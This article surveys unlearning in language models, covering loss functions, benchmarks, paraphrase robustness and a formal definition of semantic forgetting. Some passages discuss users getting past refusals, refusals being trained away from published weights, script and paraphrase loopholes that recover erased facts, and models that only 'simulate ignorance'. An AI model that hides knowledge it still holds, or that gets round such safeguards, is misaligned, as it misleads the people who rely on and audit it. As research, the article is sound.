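# Forgetting a fact or suppressing its wording: what unlearning in language models should remove, and how to tell

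## What is a language model asked to do when it must forget a fact?

Machine unlearning means removing information from a model after training. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the goal is that the model no longer gives out a particular fact, text or body of knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers and began studying it in language models around 2022.

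Language models add a difficulty to unlearning that classifiers do not, because a language model can express one fact in many ways and people can ask for it in as many. A method that stops the model from producing one sentence may not stop it from producing the others. As an example throughout, suppose that a model learned from a handful of web pages that Ilse Marant, an invented composer, was born in Tartu, Estonia.

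People want such information out of models for legal and safety reasons. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets individuals demand that their personal data be erased, for instance after they withdraw consent, as Ren, Xing and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025). Copyright holders object to training on their work, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, so that a user who gets past a model's refusals still can't obtain it.

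### A fact as a probability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Take the prompt "Where was Ilse Marant born?" and suppose that "Tartu" consists of two tokens, "Tar" and "tu". If the model gives "Tar" a probability of 0.8, and then gives "tu" 0.95, the whole answer has the probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens, the rule is

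p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model is therefore a conditional probability distribution, p(answer given prompt), over all possible answers to each prompt. Long answers get low values merely because the product has more factors. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by taking the nth root of a product of n factors, which gives about 0.87 for the example. In these terms, a model has the fact about Marant if it gives Tartu a much higher probability than Riga or Vilnius in response to a question about her birthplace.

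The model computes the probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training takes a piece of text, computes a loss (here −log p, which is small when the model assigns the text a high probability) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. A sentence about Marant changes many parameters at once, and sentences about other composers or about Estonia change many of the same ones. The finished model has no row reading "Marant, birthplace, Tartu" that an engineer could look up and delete. Removing the web page from the training data after training does not help either, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

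Maini and colleagues found this overlap when they trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on facts about invented authors and then tried to remove the facts about 5 per cent of them. The model's answers about the other invented authors also became much worse. Answers about real authors suffered less, and answers about general world facts hardly changed. They call this knowledge entanglement. Their removal method was rather crude, and the experiment doesn't show whether a better one could separate neighbouring facts.

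### What to remove and what to keep

An unlearning algorithm needs a removal request in the form of data. The forget set contains texts or question-answer pairs that represent what the model should forget, and the retain set contains examples of what it must still know. For Marant, the forget set might be a single question with its answer, and the retain set might be a few hundred questions about other composers.

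The usual standard of success is the retrained model, which a developer would get by training again from scratch without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the term retrain equivalence for cases where an unlearned model's predictions match the retrained model's within a set tolerance. Retraining for every request would cost far too much, so practical methods start from the existing model and try to approximate the retrained one. Other ideal models are possible, and the choice matters. The retrained model would not necessarily give Tartu a probability of zero, and a name that sounds Baltic might make Tartu a fairly likely answer.

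Researchers compare methods on a few public benchmarks, each with its own material to forget:

- TOFU consists of 200 authors invented by the language model GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Birthplace is among the attributes. The task is to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for the field.
- MUSE, from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Its forget sets run to 0.8 million and 1.1 million tokens. For the novels, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same series, so a model should lose the books and keep general knowledge about them.
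- RWKU targets 200 famous people. *RWKU* (2024) supplies 13,131 test items about them, more than half of which are adversarial prompts meant to draw the knowledge out, and another 11,379 about neighbouring facts that should survive.
- WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version of the paper by Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions.

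The last figure has since changed. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) list 3,668 questions for WMDP in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for comparing methods. They also separate benchmarks that first insert the facts by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, from benchmarks that target what a model already knows. TOFU and MUSE belong to the first group, and RWKU and WMDP to the second. Producing a retrained model takes little compute with TOFU, because one only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten, whereas WMDP would require repeating the original training on a filtered version of the entire training corpus.

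### The main methods and their losses

Most unlearning methods train the model further, still changing its parameters in small steps but using a different loss. Below, x and y are a prompt and its answer in the forget set, p is the model during unlearning, and p₀ is the model before unlearning.

Gradient ascent is the simplest of them. Ordinary training lowers −log p(y | x), and gradient ascent raises it, which is the same as minimising

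loss = average of log p(y | x) over the forget set

The idea is to reverse ordinary training, but this loss has no lowest value. As p(y | x) approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps lowering the answer's probability even when it is already close to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that each step also repairs some of the damage. Most of the methods below also use such a retain term.

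Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. They began from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and kept only the worse half. Their loss is

loss = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)

where β is a positive constant. This cannot fall below zero. Each step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the answer's present probability to its original one. The weight is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues use, it has dropped to about 0.4 by the time the answer is a million times less probable than before. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

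SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected that NPO measures success by distance from p₀, and so spends effort on answers that the original model barely knew while neglecting those it had memorised well. Short answers also came off badly. On TOFU, they scored how closely an unlearned model resembles the retrained one with the p-value of a statistical test, where 1 means no detectable difference. NPO reached 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. Their loss, in its standard setting, is

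loss = (2/β) · average of log(1 + p(y | x)^(β/n))

with n again the number of tokens in the answer. The nth root of p(y | x) is a kind of average probability per token, so length no longer distorts the comparison.

The methods differ greatly in how much they damage the model. Fan and colleagues used each method to make a model forget 5 per cent of TOFU's authors, then measured model utility, a score between 0 and 1 for questions outside the forget set. The original model scored 0.62, compared with 0.00 after gradient ascent, 0.57 after NPO and 0.58 after SimNPO. On the comparison with the retrained model, SimNPO scored 0.99, NPO 0.79 and gradient ascent below 0.01. These results provide little evidence about how the models respond to differently worded questions because, as Dorna and colleagues point out, TOFU's evaluation reuses the training questions.

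Refusal tuning works by replacement. It pairs each question in the forget set with a sentence such as "I do not know the answer" and trains the model to give that sentence:

loss = −average of log p(refusal | x) over the forget set − average of log p(y | x) over the retain set

Maini and colleagues used a hundred versions of the refusal. The forget part of this loss does not include the true answer. Training makes the refusal more likely, and the true answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one.

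Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) intervenes earlier in the computation. Between the incoming tokens and the final probabilities, the network's layers compute long lists of numbers, its activations. RMU picks a layer and trains the model so that the activations h(x) for forget-set text move towards a fixed random vector, while activations for retain-set text stay where they were:

loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

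Here h₀ denotes the original model's activations, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the second part. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that the direction u is random, so it is unrelated to the content of the text. Later layers then receive scrambled input.

The early version of the WMDP paper used a similar two-part loss called CUT, but its direction did depend on content. Li and colleagues calculated the direction by taking the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice in a field such as bioterrorism and subtracting those for a prompt that calls it an expert. Their forget set for biosecurity consisted of research papers, and they did not train on the benchmark's questions. The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would give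 25. Its accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, although its knowledge of ordinary virology declined sharply.

Gradient ascent, the NPO family and refusal tuning all train on particular strings. If the forget set pairs "Where was Ilse Marant born?" with "Ilse Marant was born in Tartu", gradient ascent and NPO lower p(y | x) for that exact pair. The loss does not include the sentence "Marant's birthplace is Tartu". *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly describes SimNPO as suppressing target responses at the sequence level. Other wordings can still become less likely, because they depend on many of the same parameters, but the loss does not require it. RMU also needs particular texts as input, but it has no answer string to suppress. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes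 the two methods by where they act, NPO on the output space and RMU on hidden representations.

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intended. They count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and refusal tuning and RMU as attempts to suppress its expression. But they also review evidence that many of the methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

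### One fact in six wordings

The fact about Marant can reach a model in at least the following forms.

| Form | Wording | Response that gives the fact away |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The composer Ilse Marant was born in Tartu. | High probability for "Tartu" after "born in" |
| Direct question | Where was the composer Ilse Marant born? | Tartu |
| Reverse question | Which composer was born in Tartu? | Ilse Marant |
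| Multiple-choice item | Where was Ilse Marant born? A: Riga. B: Tartu. C: Vilnius. D: Turku. | B |
| Translation (German) | Die Komponistin Ilse Marant wurde in Tartu geboren. | High probability for "Tartu" after "wurde in" |
| Indirect question | Which river flows through the city where Ilse Marant was born? | The Emajõgi |

The direct, reverse and indirect questions follow a pattern from *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which builds test questions around real events. One fact is that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The direct question asks for the number of seconds, and the reverse question gives the number and asks for the shuttle. The indirect question refers to the disaster of January 1986 without naming Challenger. The paper allows methods to train on direct and reverse questions but keeps the indirect ones for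 the test. Marant's indirect question hides the city instead of the person.

The responses in the last column have little text in common. A model can answer the multiple-choice item with the letter B, so a loss that lowers the probability of the string "Tartu" does not directly affect that answer. The reverse question requires a different name, and more than one is correct because real composers have come from Tartu too. German keeps the city's spelling, but Russian writes it Тарту, which uses different tokens. The river question requires a second fact, that the Emajõgi flows through Tartu, and a model could answer it without writing the city's name. Whether this question asks for the same fact or for a consequence of it depends on what one counts as the same fact. Any definition of semantic forgetting, the loss of a fact under every wording that states it or asks for it, also depends on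 that choice.

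## When do two sentences carry the same fact, and what is it to forget that fact?

Yu and colleagues distinguish superficial forgetting, which suppresses one phrasing of an unwanted response but leaves other phrasings with the same meaning intact, from deep forgetting, which suppresses all reasonable paraphrases. Suppose a developer applies gradient ascent to "Ilse Marant was born in Tartu". The forgetting is superficial if that sentence becomes very unlikely but the model still readily answers "Her birthplace is Tartu", and deep if both sentences become unlikely.

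They tested the distinction with 40 unsafe prompts, each paired with two differently phrased harmful answers and one refusal. They trained six Llama-3.2-3B models on all three kinds of answer, each in a different order, and then used gradient ascent against one of the harmful answers. In four models, only the targeted answer became less likely. In the other two, the second harmful answer did too, until both were less likely than the refusal. Since the data and the unlearning method were the same throughout, the method alone does not determine how deep the forgetting goes. The experiment had only one alternative phrasing per prompt, though, so "deep" here means that one paraphrase became less likely, not that all reasonable paraphrases did.

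Both definitions vary the wording of the answer but keep the question fixed. A model could lose every phrasing of the answer to "Where was Ilse Marant born?" and still pick Tartu from a list of four cities. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) calls this weakness form-dependent bias. Semantic forgetting is broader than deep forgetting because it also covers every way of asking, in any question format, language or script. Deep unlearning is a separate goal from deep forgetting, and also covers other facts from which the target follows.

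Sometimes two wordings clearly ask for the same fact, as when only the script differs. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tried to make a model forget facts about invented authors, using Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters. For a question about one author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they wrote the same question in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. For most other rewordings, we first have to decide whether the content has stayed the same.

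### Three criteria for the same content

Two such sentences express the same thing, which philosophers call a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions as what people can share when they believe the same thing, and as what is primarily true or false. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as when a German says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker says "Snow is white" (King 2024, *Structured Propositions*). Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide propositions, which leads to disagreement about what counts as forgetting one.

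One criterion is that the two sentences have the same truth conditions, meaning they are true in exactly the same possible worlds, or ways things could have been. "Ilse Marant was born in Tartu" and "Tartu is Ilse Marant's birthplace" clearly meet it. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so "17 is prime" and "there is no largest prime" meet it too, and under this criterion a model that had to forget one theorem would have to forget them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) explains that concepts are called hyperintensional if they distinguish between contents that are true in the same possible worlds. Knowledge seems to be one of these concepts, because a person can know that 17 is prime without knowing that there is no largest prime.

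Where someone was born is not a necessary truth, but names cause a similar problem. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, want a model that has unlearned the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" (Prince William) to fail also on "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?" On a common philosophical account, a name refers to the same person in every possible world, so the two questions are about the same fact. A language model might still be able to answer only one of them, as a person might.

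Another criterion is mutual entailment, which means that each sentence follows from the other. If "follows" means being true in every world where the other sentence is true, this is the same as the earlier criterion. In practice, researchers use a looser test, in which a second model judges whether a reader would infer each sentence from the other. The method comes from work on uncertainty. When a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", its uncertainty is mostly about the phrasing, not the city. *Semantic Entropy Probes* describes how to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

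 The procedure in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) is to sample several answers to a question and sort them one at a time. An answer joins an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise it starts a new group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) then adds up the probabilities within each group c:

p(c | x) = sum of p(s | x) over all answers s in c

The semantic entropy, −Σ p(c | x) · log p(c | x), is low when one group has nearly all the probability. For unlearning, the group totals are useful even without the entropy. Suppose the model gives "Ilse Marant was born in Tartu" a probability of 0.5 and "Her birthplace is Tartu" 0.3, for a group total of 0.8. Unlearning cuts the first sentence to 0.01, but the second rises to 0.7. The targeted sentence is now fifty times less likely, but the group total has only dropped to 0.71, whereas deep forgetting would have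 lowered it much more.

The entailment test works reasonably well. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two versions of it agreed with a human rater on 80 to 89 per cent of answer pairs. Many of its errors come from being too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which two accurate answers fail the test because one adds a correct detail or puts the information in a different order. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports an average similarity of only 0.29 for 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence that names Paris as the French capital.

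General measures of sentence similarity have the opposite fault of scoring sentences as similar even when they state different facts. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a standard sentence encoder gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91. Someone using such an encoder to look for leaks could count "born in Riga" as a leak of "born in Tartu".

Hoche and colleagues propose that two replies match if they give the same answer to the question. They sampled replies from Llama-3.1-8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained an encoder to put correct replies close together and wrong ones further away. Replacing the usual comparison with this encoder improved uncertainty estimates in 120 of 126 settings. Their goal was to spot unreliable answers, but an unlearning test needs much the same comparison, because a reply that contains "Tartu"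 reveals the fact whatever else it contains.

The training method assumes that all correct replies to a question mean the same thing. This assumption fails for "Which composer was born in Tartu?", which has several correct answers, and for "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", since Prince Harry is also a correct answer. Two questions can also share an answer without asking for the same fact. The answer to "Which city has Estonia's oldest university?" is also Tartu, and the model should keep that fact.

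The table compares five replies to the question "Where was Ilse Marant born?" with the sentence "Ilse Marant was born in Tartu". For the second row, suppose that Marant's legal name is Ilse Kask.

| Reply | Same truth conditions? | Does each entail the other? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu. | Yes, if read together with the question | Yes, though automated tests often miss it | Yes |
| Ilse Kask was born in Tartu. | Yes | Only for a reader who knows both names | Yes |
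| The Estonian city where Ilse Marant was born is Tartu. | No | Only for a reader who knows that Tartu is in Estonia | Yes |
| Ilse Marant was born in Tartu in 1931. | No | No, the year is extra | Yes |
| Ilse Marant was born in Estonia. | No | No, the city is missing | Correct but less exact |

The third row adds a presupposition, something the sentence takes for granted. Presuppositions do more harm in questions than in statements. "In which Estonian city was Ilse Marant born?" has the same correct answer as the original question, but it reveals the country. A model never trained on text about Marant could guess Tartu from a short list of Estonian cities, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model retains the fact.

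We can combine these criteria into a workable rule. We compare two replies by whether they give the same answer to the question. We compare two questions by writing each complete answer as a statement and comparing the truth conditions, and we also check whether either question contains a hint. By this rule, the direct and reverse questions about Marant concern the same fact, because "Marant was born in Tartu" answers both. The question about the river concerns a different fact, because the Emajõgi could have taken another course without changing where Marant was born.

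Wang and colleagues draw the boundary more widely and would also have the model forget the answer to "When is Prince Charles' son's birthday?" A model that has lost the link between father and son should fail that question, but it could still give Prince William's birthday when asked about him by name. The removal request has to specify whether it should.

### Where paraphrase turns into inference

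Linguists who classify paraphrases have had the same difficulty. The Extended Paraphrase Typology in *ETPC* (Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó, 2018) lists 25 types of change, including spelling, word order, synonyms, active and passive voice, different names for the same thing, added or deleted material, and general inference. By its classification, eleven of these types can either preserve the meaning or change it.

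Context often determines whether two wordings carry the same fact. In one of their news examples, "the cargo" and "the explosives" are interchangeable because the ship in the story was carrying explosives. In another, replacing "beat" with "battled" changes the fact, though it looks like an ordinary substitution, because a man who battled cancer has not necessarily beaten it.

Kovatchev and colleagues applied the typology to 5,801 sentence pairs. Added or deleted material made up about a quarter of the meaning-preserving changes in the paraphrase pairs and 52 per cent of the meaning-changing differences in the other pairs. The annotators were expert linguists, and their main problem was deciding which differences were substantial.

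The fact about Marant can be reworded along the same scale. Hardly anyone would object to replacing "was born in" with "is a native of". A sentence that replaces her name with "the composer of the Emajõgi Suite" (an invented piece) conveys the fact only to readers who know who wrote the piece. "Marant's mother was in Tartu on the day Ilse was born" leaves readers to infer the birthplace, though the inference is very safe. No step on this scale is the obvious place to stop, so the test's designer has to choose one, and a method will usually look better if the test includes only close rewordings.

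Skow and colleagues used the typology to build such a test. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of TOFU's 4,000 questions using the types of change that suited it, which produced 52,916 versions, about 13 per question. One type, identity, leaves the question unchanged and serves as a control. Their definitions of addition and deletion require only approximately the same overall meaning, so a rewritten question can gain or lose a hint. Some of the difference between types could therefore come from content rather than wording.

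### Refusing everywhere is not ignorance

Whether the information is still in a model's parameters is a separate question from how the model responds to different wordings. Ren and colleagues use this question to divide unlearning methods into those intended to remove information and those intended to suppress it. Besides gradient ascent and its variants, removal-intended methods include task arithmetic, which trains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original. Suppression-intended methods are meant to keep the information out of the output, though the model may still contain it. Besides refusal tuning and RMU, they include instructions added to the prompt, filters that block particular answer tokens, and training on false answers.

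The taxonomy classifies aims, and a method may not achieve its aim. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent in practice teaches a model to do badly whenever it detects forget-set material, and they conclude that such a model "simulates ignorance". They cite an experiment in which Thaker and colleagues placed a forget-set question next to a retain-set question, and the unlearned model failed on the retain question too. Simply losing some facts would not explain that failure.

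Here, information counts as still in a model if someone can recover it without supplying it themselves. The condition that they not supply it is necessary because, as Ren and colleagues report, artificial inputs optimised to produce a chosen answer can make a model output facts it was never trained on.

Behaviour and stored information can combine in four ways:

| | Information still in the model | Information not in the model |
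|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour under every wording | The model refuses every question about Marant, but "Tartu" returns after training on unrelated questions weakens the refusals. | A retrained model that never saw the web pages always replies that it does not know. |
| Behaviour changes with the wording | After gradient ascent on one sentence, the model fails the direct question but picks Tartu in the multiple-choice item. | A retrained model guesses Riga when asked where Marant was born, and Tartu when asked in which Estonian city. |

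The refusing model would do well on many tests. Ye and colleagues count a refusal as forgetting if the probability of the correct answer falls substantially and consistently across formats. But the model must recognise Marant to refuse. Asked about twenty obscure Baltic composers, it would guess or admit ignorance for nineteen and refuse for one, so a user could infer whose data the developer tried to remove. Training the model on false answers hides that person's identity better. A model that always places Marant's birth in Riga looks as if it had never learned the fact, but it may still contain the true answer, and it now gives users a false one.

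The retrained model does not have the fact, and its guesses differ only because one question contains a hint and the other does not. Variation across wordings therefore does not by itself show that a model has kept a fact. We also need to know how a model without the information would respond to the same wordings.

How much it matters whether information is removed or only suppressed depends on why the developer wants it gone. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge and for many commercial products. It is doubtful that suppression is enough for harmful knowledge. The WMDP paper proposes unlearning precisely because some users get past a model's refusals, and if a developer publishes the parameters, anyone with modest resources can try to train the refusals away.

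### When only the wording should go

Reciting a text is also different from knowing what it says. A model may reproduce a page of a biography word for word and still answer questions about it badly. It may also know where Marant was born without being able to recite any page that says so.

For copyright, the problem is often recitation, because copyright generally protects an author's expression and leaves others free to state the facts. If the publisher of a Marant biography objects that a chatbot reproduces whole pages, the developer needs to stop the recitation but doesn't need to remove her birthplace. A method that also made "Marant's birthplace is Tartu" unlikely would remove too much. The Harry Potter task in MUSE has the same aim.

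Ren and colleagues describe a loss by Russinovich and colleagues that suits this purpose. At a given point in the memorised passage, it removes the model's most likely next token from the distribution and rescales the rest. Suppose the biography continues with "harbour", and the model gives "harbour" 0.9, "quay" 0.06 and "river" 0.04. Without "harbour", the other two become 0.6 and 0.4, and training moves the model towards those values. The model then continues with a plausible word that the author did not write, and the text soon departs from the original. The loss does not apply to other sentences that state the same facts. The publisher's case requires this, but it would be a serious defect in a privacy case.

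Even here the developer cannot target a single string, because a translation or a copy with a few words changed can still infringe copyright. The model has to stop reproducing the biography in Russian as well as in English, but it may still say in either language that Marant was born in Tartu.

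## How can indifference to wording be defined as closeness to an ideal model?

Even a model without the fact about Marant may answer differently when the wording changes. We can therefore define semantic forgetting by comparison with such a model. The unlearned model should respond to every wording that asks for the fact as the model without the fact would.

Existing statements of the goal rarely single out the wordings of one fact. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, want the unlearned model to approximately match the retrained one on every possible input. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, defend the same goal for image classifiers. Many unlearning methods for classifiers only make them worse on the images they should forget, for example by training them on random labels. A classifier retrained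 without one photograph of a cat would probably still recognise the cat, because it has seen other cats. Training the original classifier to label that photograph a chair therefore moves it further from the retrained classifier's behaviour.

### The definition

Let f be the fact, and let E(f) be the set of all prompts that ask for it or invite the model to complete a statement of it. For Marant, E(f) contains the direct and reverse questions, the multiple-choice item and the German translation. It does not contain the question about the river, which concerns a different fact. For a prompt x and an answer y, let pU(y | x) be the probability under the unlearned model and pO(y | x) the probability under the ideal model (O is for oracle, another name for it). Finally, let D be a distance between two probability distributions. The unlearned model has semantically forgotten f within a tolerance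 e if

D(pU(· | x), pO(· | x)) ≤ e for every prompt x in E(f)

The dot means that D takes in the probabilities of all possible answers, not just one.

A convenient choice for D is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all answers y

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same group of answers. If e is 0.05, the probability of any answer or group of answers must be within five percentage points of its probability under the ideal model.

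The comparison with a retrained model on every input comes from Cho and colleagues, and the grouping of questions by the fact they ask for, as in E(f), comes from Skow and colleagues. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every rewording. We combined these into a single condition with one tolerance. The derivations below are also ours, though they use only standard properties of total variation distance.

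The tolerance limits how well anyone can tell the two models apart from a single answer. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the models, gives the chosen one a prompt and shows you the answer. If you know both distributions, your best guess about which model produced it is right with probability ½ + TV/2. That is 52.5 per cent at a distance of 0.05, barely better than chance, and 80 per cent at 0.60. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) bases its definition of unlearning on a similar game, borrowed from cryptography, in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model.

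An older and stricter definition compares the models' parameters. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so repeated training yields a distribution over possible parameter values. Under (ε, δ)-unlearning, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, present it, every set R of parameter values must satisfy

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

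and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. (The e in e^ε is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the tolerance.) When ε is 0, this says that the two distributions over parameters are within δ of each other in total variation. Generating an answer from the parameters cannot increase that distance. If we average over the chance in training, answers to every prompt then lie within δ too, and the condition above holds with e equal to δ. The reverse does not follow, because models with very different parameters can give the same answers.

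Neither definition requires the unlearned model to give wrong answers to forget-set questions. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that the retrained model may infer some of the right answers from other data, in which case the unlearned model should get them right too.

The condition doesn't constrain the model's behavior on prompts outside E(f), so a model that forgot every composer's birthplace, including Marant's, could satisfy it perfectly. A developer has to add a second condition for the prompts where the model should keep its knowledge, and the ideal model can serve as the standard there too.

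### From closeness to invariance

The definition compares two models on one wording at a time, and nowhere does it require an unlearned model to treat two wordings alike. That follows from it, however, to the extent that the ideal model treats them alike. Take two wordings x and x′ from E(f), and let d be the distance between the ideal model's answers to them. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. We can go from the unlearned model's answers on x to its answers on x′ by way of the ideal model:

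TV(pU(· | x), pU(· | x′))
≤ TV(pU(· | x), pO(· | x)) + TV(pO(· | x), pO(· | x′)) + TV(pO(· | x′), pU(· | x′))
≤ e + d + e = 2e + d

If the tolerance is 0.05 and the ideal model's answers differ by 0.03, the unlearned model's answers can differ by at most 0.13.

The bound does not force d to be small, nor should it. The ideal model might name Tartu with probability 0.02 on the plain question and 0.30 on "In which Estonian city was Ilse Marant born?", which hints at the answer. An unlearned model that gave Tartu the same probability on both questions would differ from the ideal by at least 0.14 on one of them.

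The inequality can also be used to detect failure. If the unlearned model's answers to two wordings differ by Δ, then e must be at least (Δ − d)/2. A tester who can't retrain may still have good reason to think that d is small, meaning that a model without the fact would treat the two wordings almost alike. A large Δ, measured on the unlearned model alone, then shows that this model is far from the ideal on at least one of them.

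This argument requires a measure of difference that obeys the triangle inequality, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all answers, does not. Mirlach and colleagues use this divergence to state their ideal objective, and FADE, the metric that Cho and colleagues propose, adds it up in both directions. But total variation distance does obey the inequality, and it is never more than the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.005 therefore guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.05, which the argument can use instead.

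The converse is false, because a model can be indifferent to wording and still be far from the ideal. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every question about Marant gives the same answer under every wording, so the distance between its answers is zero. But if the ideal model usually guesses a city, the refusing model is far from it. If the original model names Tartu with probability 0.90 under every wording, it is also perfectly invariant, even though it has forgotten nothing.

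Invariance can extend closeness from one wording to others. Suppose that the unlearned model is within e of the ideal on a single wording x, and that its answers to x and x′ differ by at most a. If the ideal model's own answers to the two wordings differ by at most d, then by the triangle inequality the unlearned model is within a + e + d of the ideal on x′. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a decomposition of this form for two data distributions instead of two wordings, and also includes a term for the reference model's own change between them. Testing one wording carefully is therefore enough if there is independent evidence of invariance, but most unlearning methods lack such evidence.

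### The worst wording or the average one

Because the condition must hold for every prompt in E(f), the wording with the largest distance decides. Retrain equivalence, in the version of Yu and colleagues, uses an average instead. They take m test points x₁ to xₘ and compute

RE distance = (1/m) · sum of ‖PredU(xᵢ) − PredO(xᵢ)‖² over the m points

where PredU and PredO are the predictions of the unlearned and the retrained model. Retrain equivalence holds if this number is no larger than a set tolerance. (They use it to prove that some unlearning methods can't reach the retrained model from every training history.)

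The squared distance on a single wording can be as large as m times the tolerance if the models agree on all the others. Suppose each prediction is a pair of probabilities, one for Tartu and one for everything else. With 100 wordings and a tolerance of 0.01, the unlearned model could give Tartu a probability of 0.72 on one wording, compared with 0.02 for the ideal model. The squared distance there is 2 × 0.70² = 0.98, so the average over all 100 wordings is 0.0098, which is within the tolerance.

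A general test set makes matters worse, because few of its questions concern the fact. Suppose six of 10,000 questions ask for Marant's birthplace. The original model gives Tartu a probability of 0.90 on those six and matches the retrained model on the rest. Its RE distance is about 0.0009, so with a tolerance of 0.001 it would pass without any unlearning. Restricting the test to E(f) fixes this problem, and taking the maximum fixes the previous one.

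Singh and colleagues test unlearning by the worst case over rewordings. They have several language models paraphrase each question, and they also ask each paraphrase after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourages the model to answer. Another model judges the replies, and they count the fact as still present if any reply is correct. They use the worst case because someone with a legal right to erasure wants the information to be unrecoverable, not just hard to recover on average. On their own dataset of little-known facts, using 15 paraphrases per question raised the accuracy measured on the forget set after unlearning by up to 43 per cent, compared with asking each question once.

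It also raised the accuracy of the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by 31 per cent. More attempts give any model more chances to be right. A model that names Tartu with probability 0.02 on each of 15 paraphrases, independently, will name it at least once 26 per cent of the time. Counting correct replies thus penalises a model that is only guessing as well as one that still has the fact. The definition avoids this because it takes the largest distance from the ideal model under any wording, and that distance is zero for a model that guesses Tartu at the ideal model's rate of 0.02 each time.

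For facts the model should keep, the average over paraphrases is more sensible than the worst case. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores the forget set by its worst paraphrase and the retain set by the mean, since a paraphrase may lead the model to word a correct answer differently. Failing to understand one clumsy wording is also weak evidence that the model has lost a neighbouring fact, whereas any wording that extracts Tartu is a leak.

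E(f) is infinite, so no test can cover all of it. The largest distance found in a test is a lower bound on the worst case, so testing can refute the condition but can't establish it.

### Whole outputs or only their meaning

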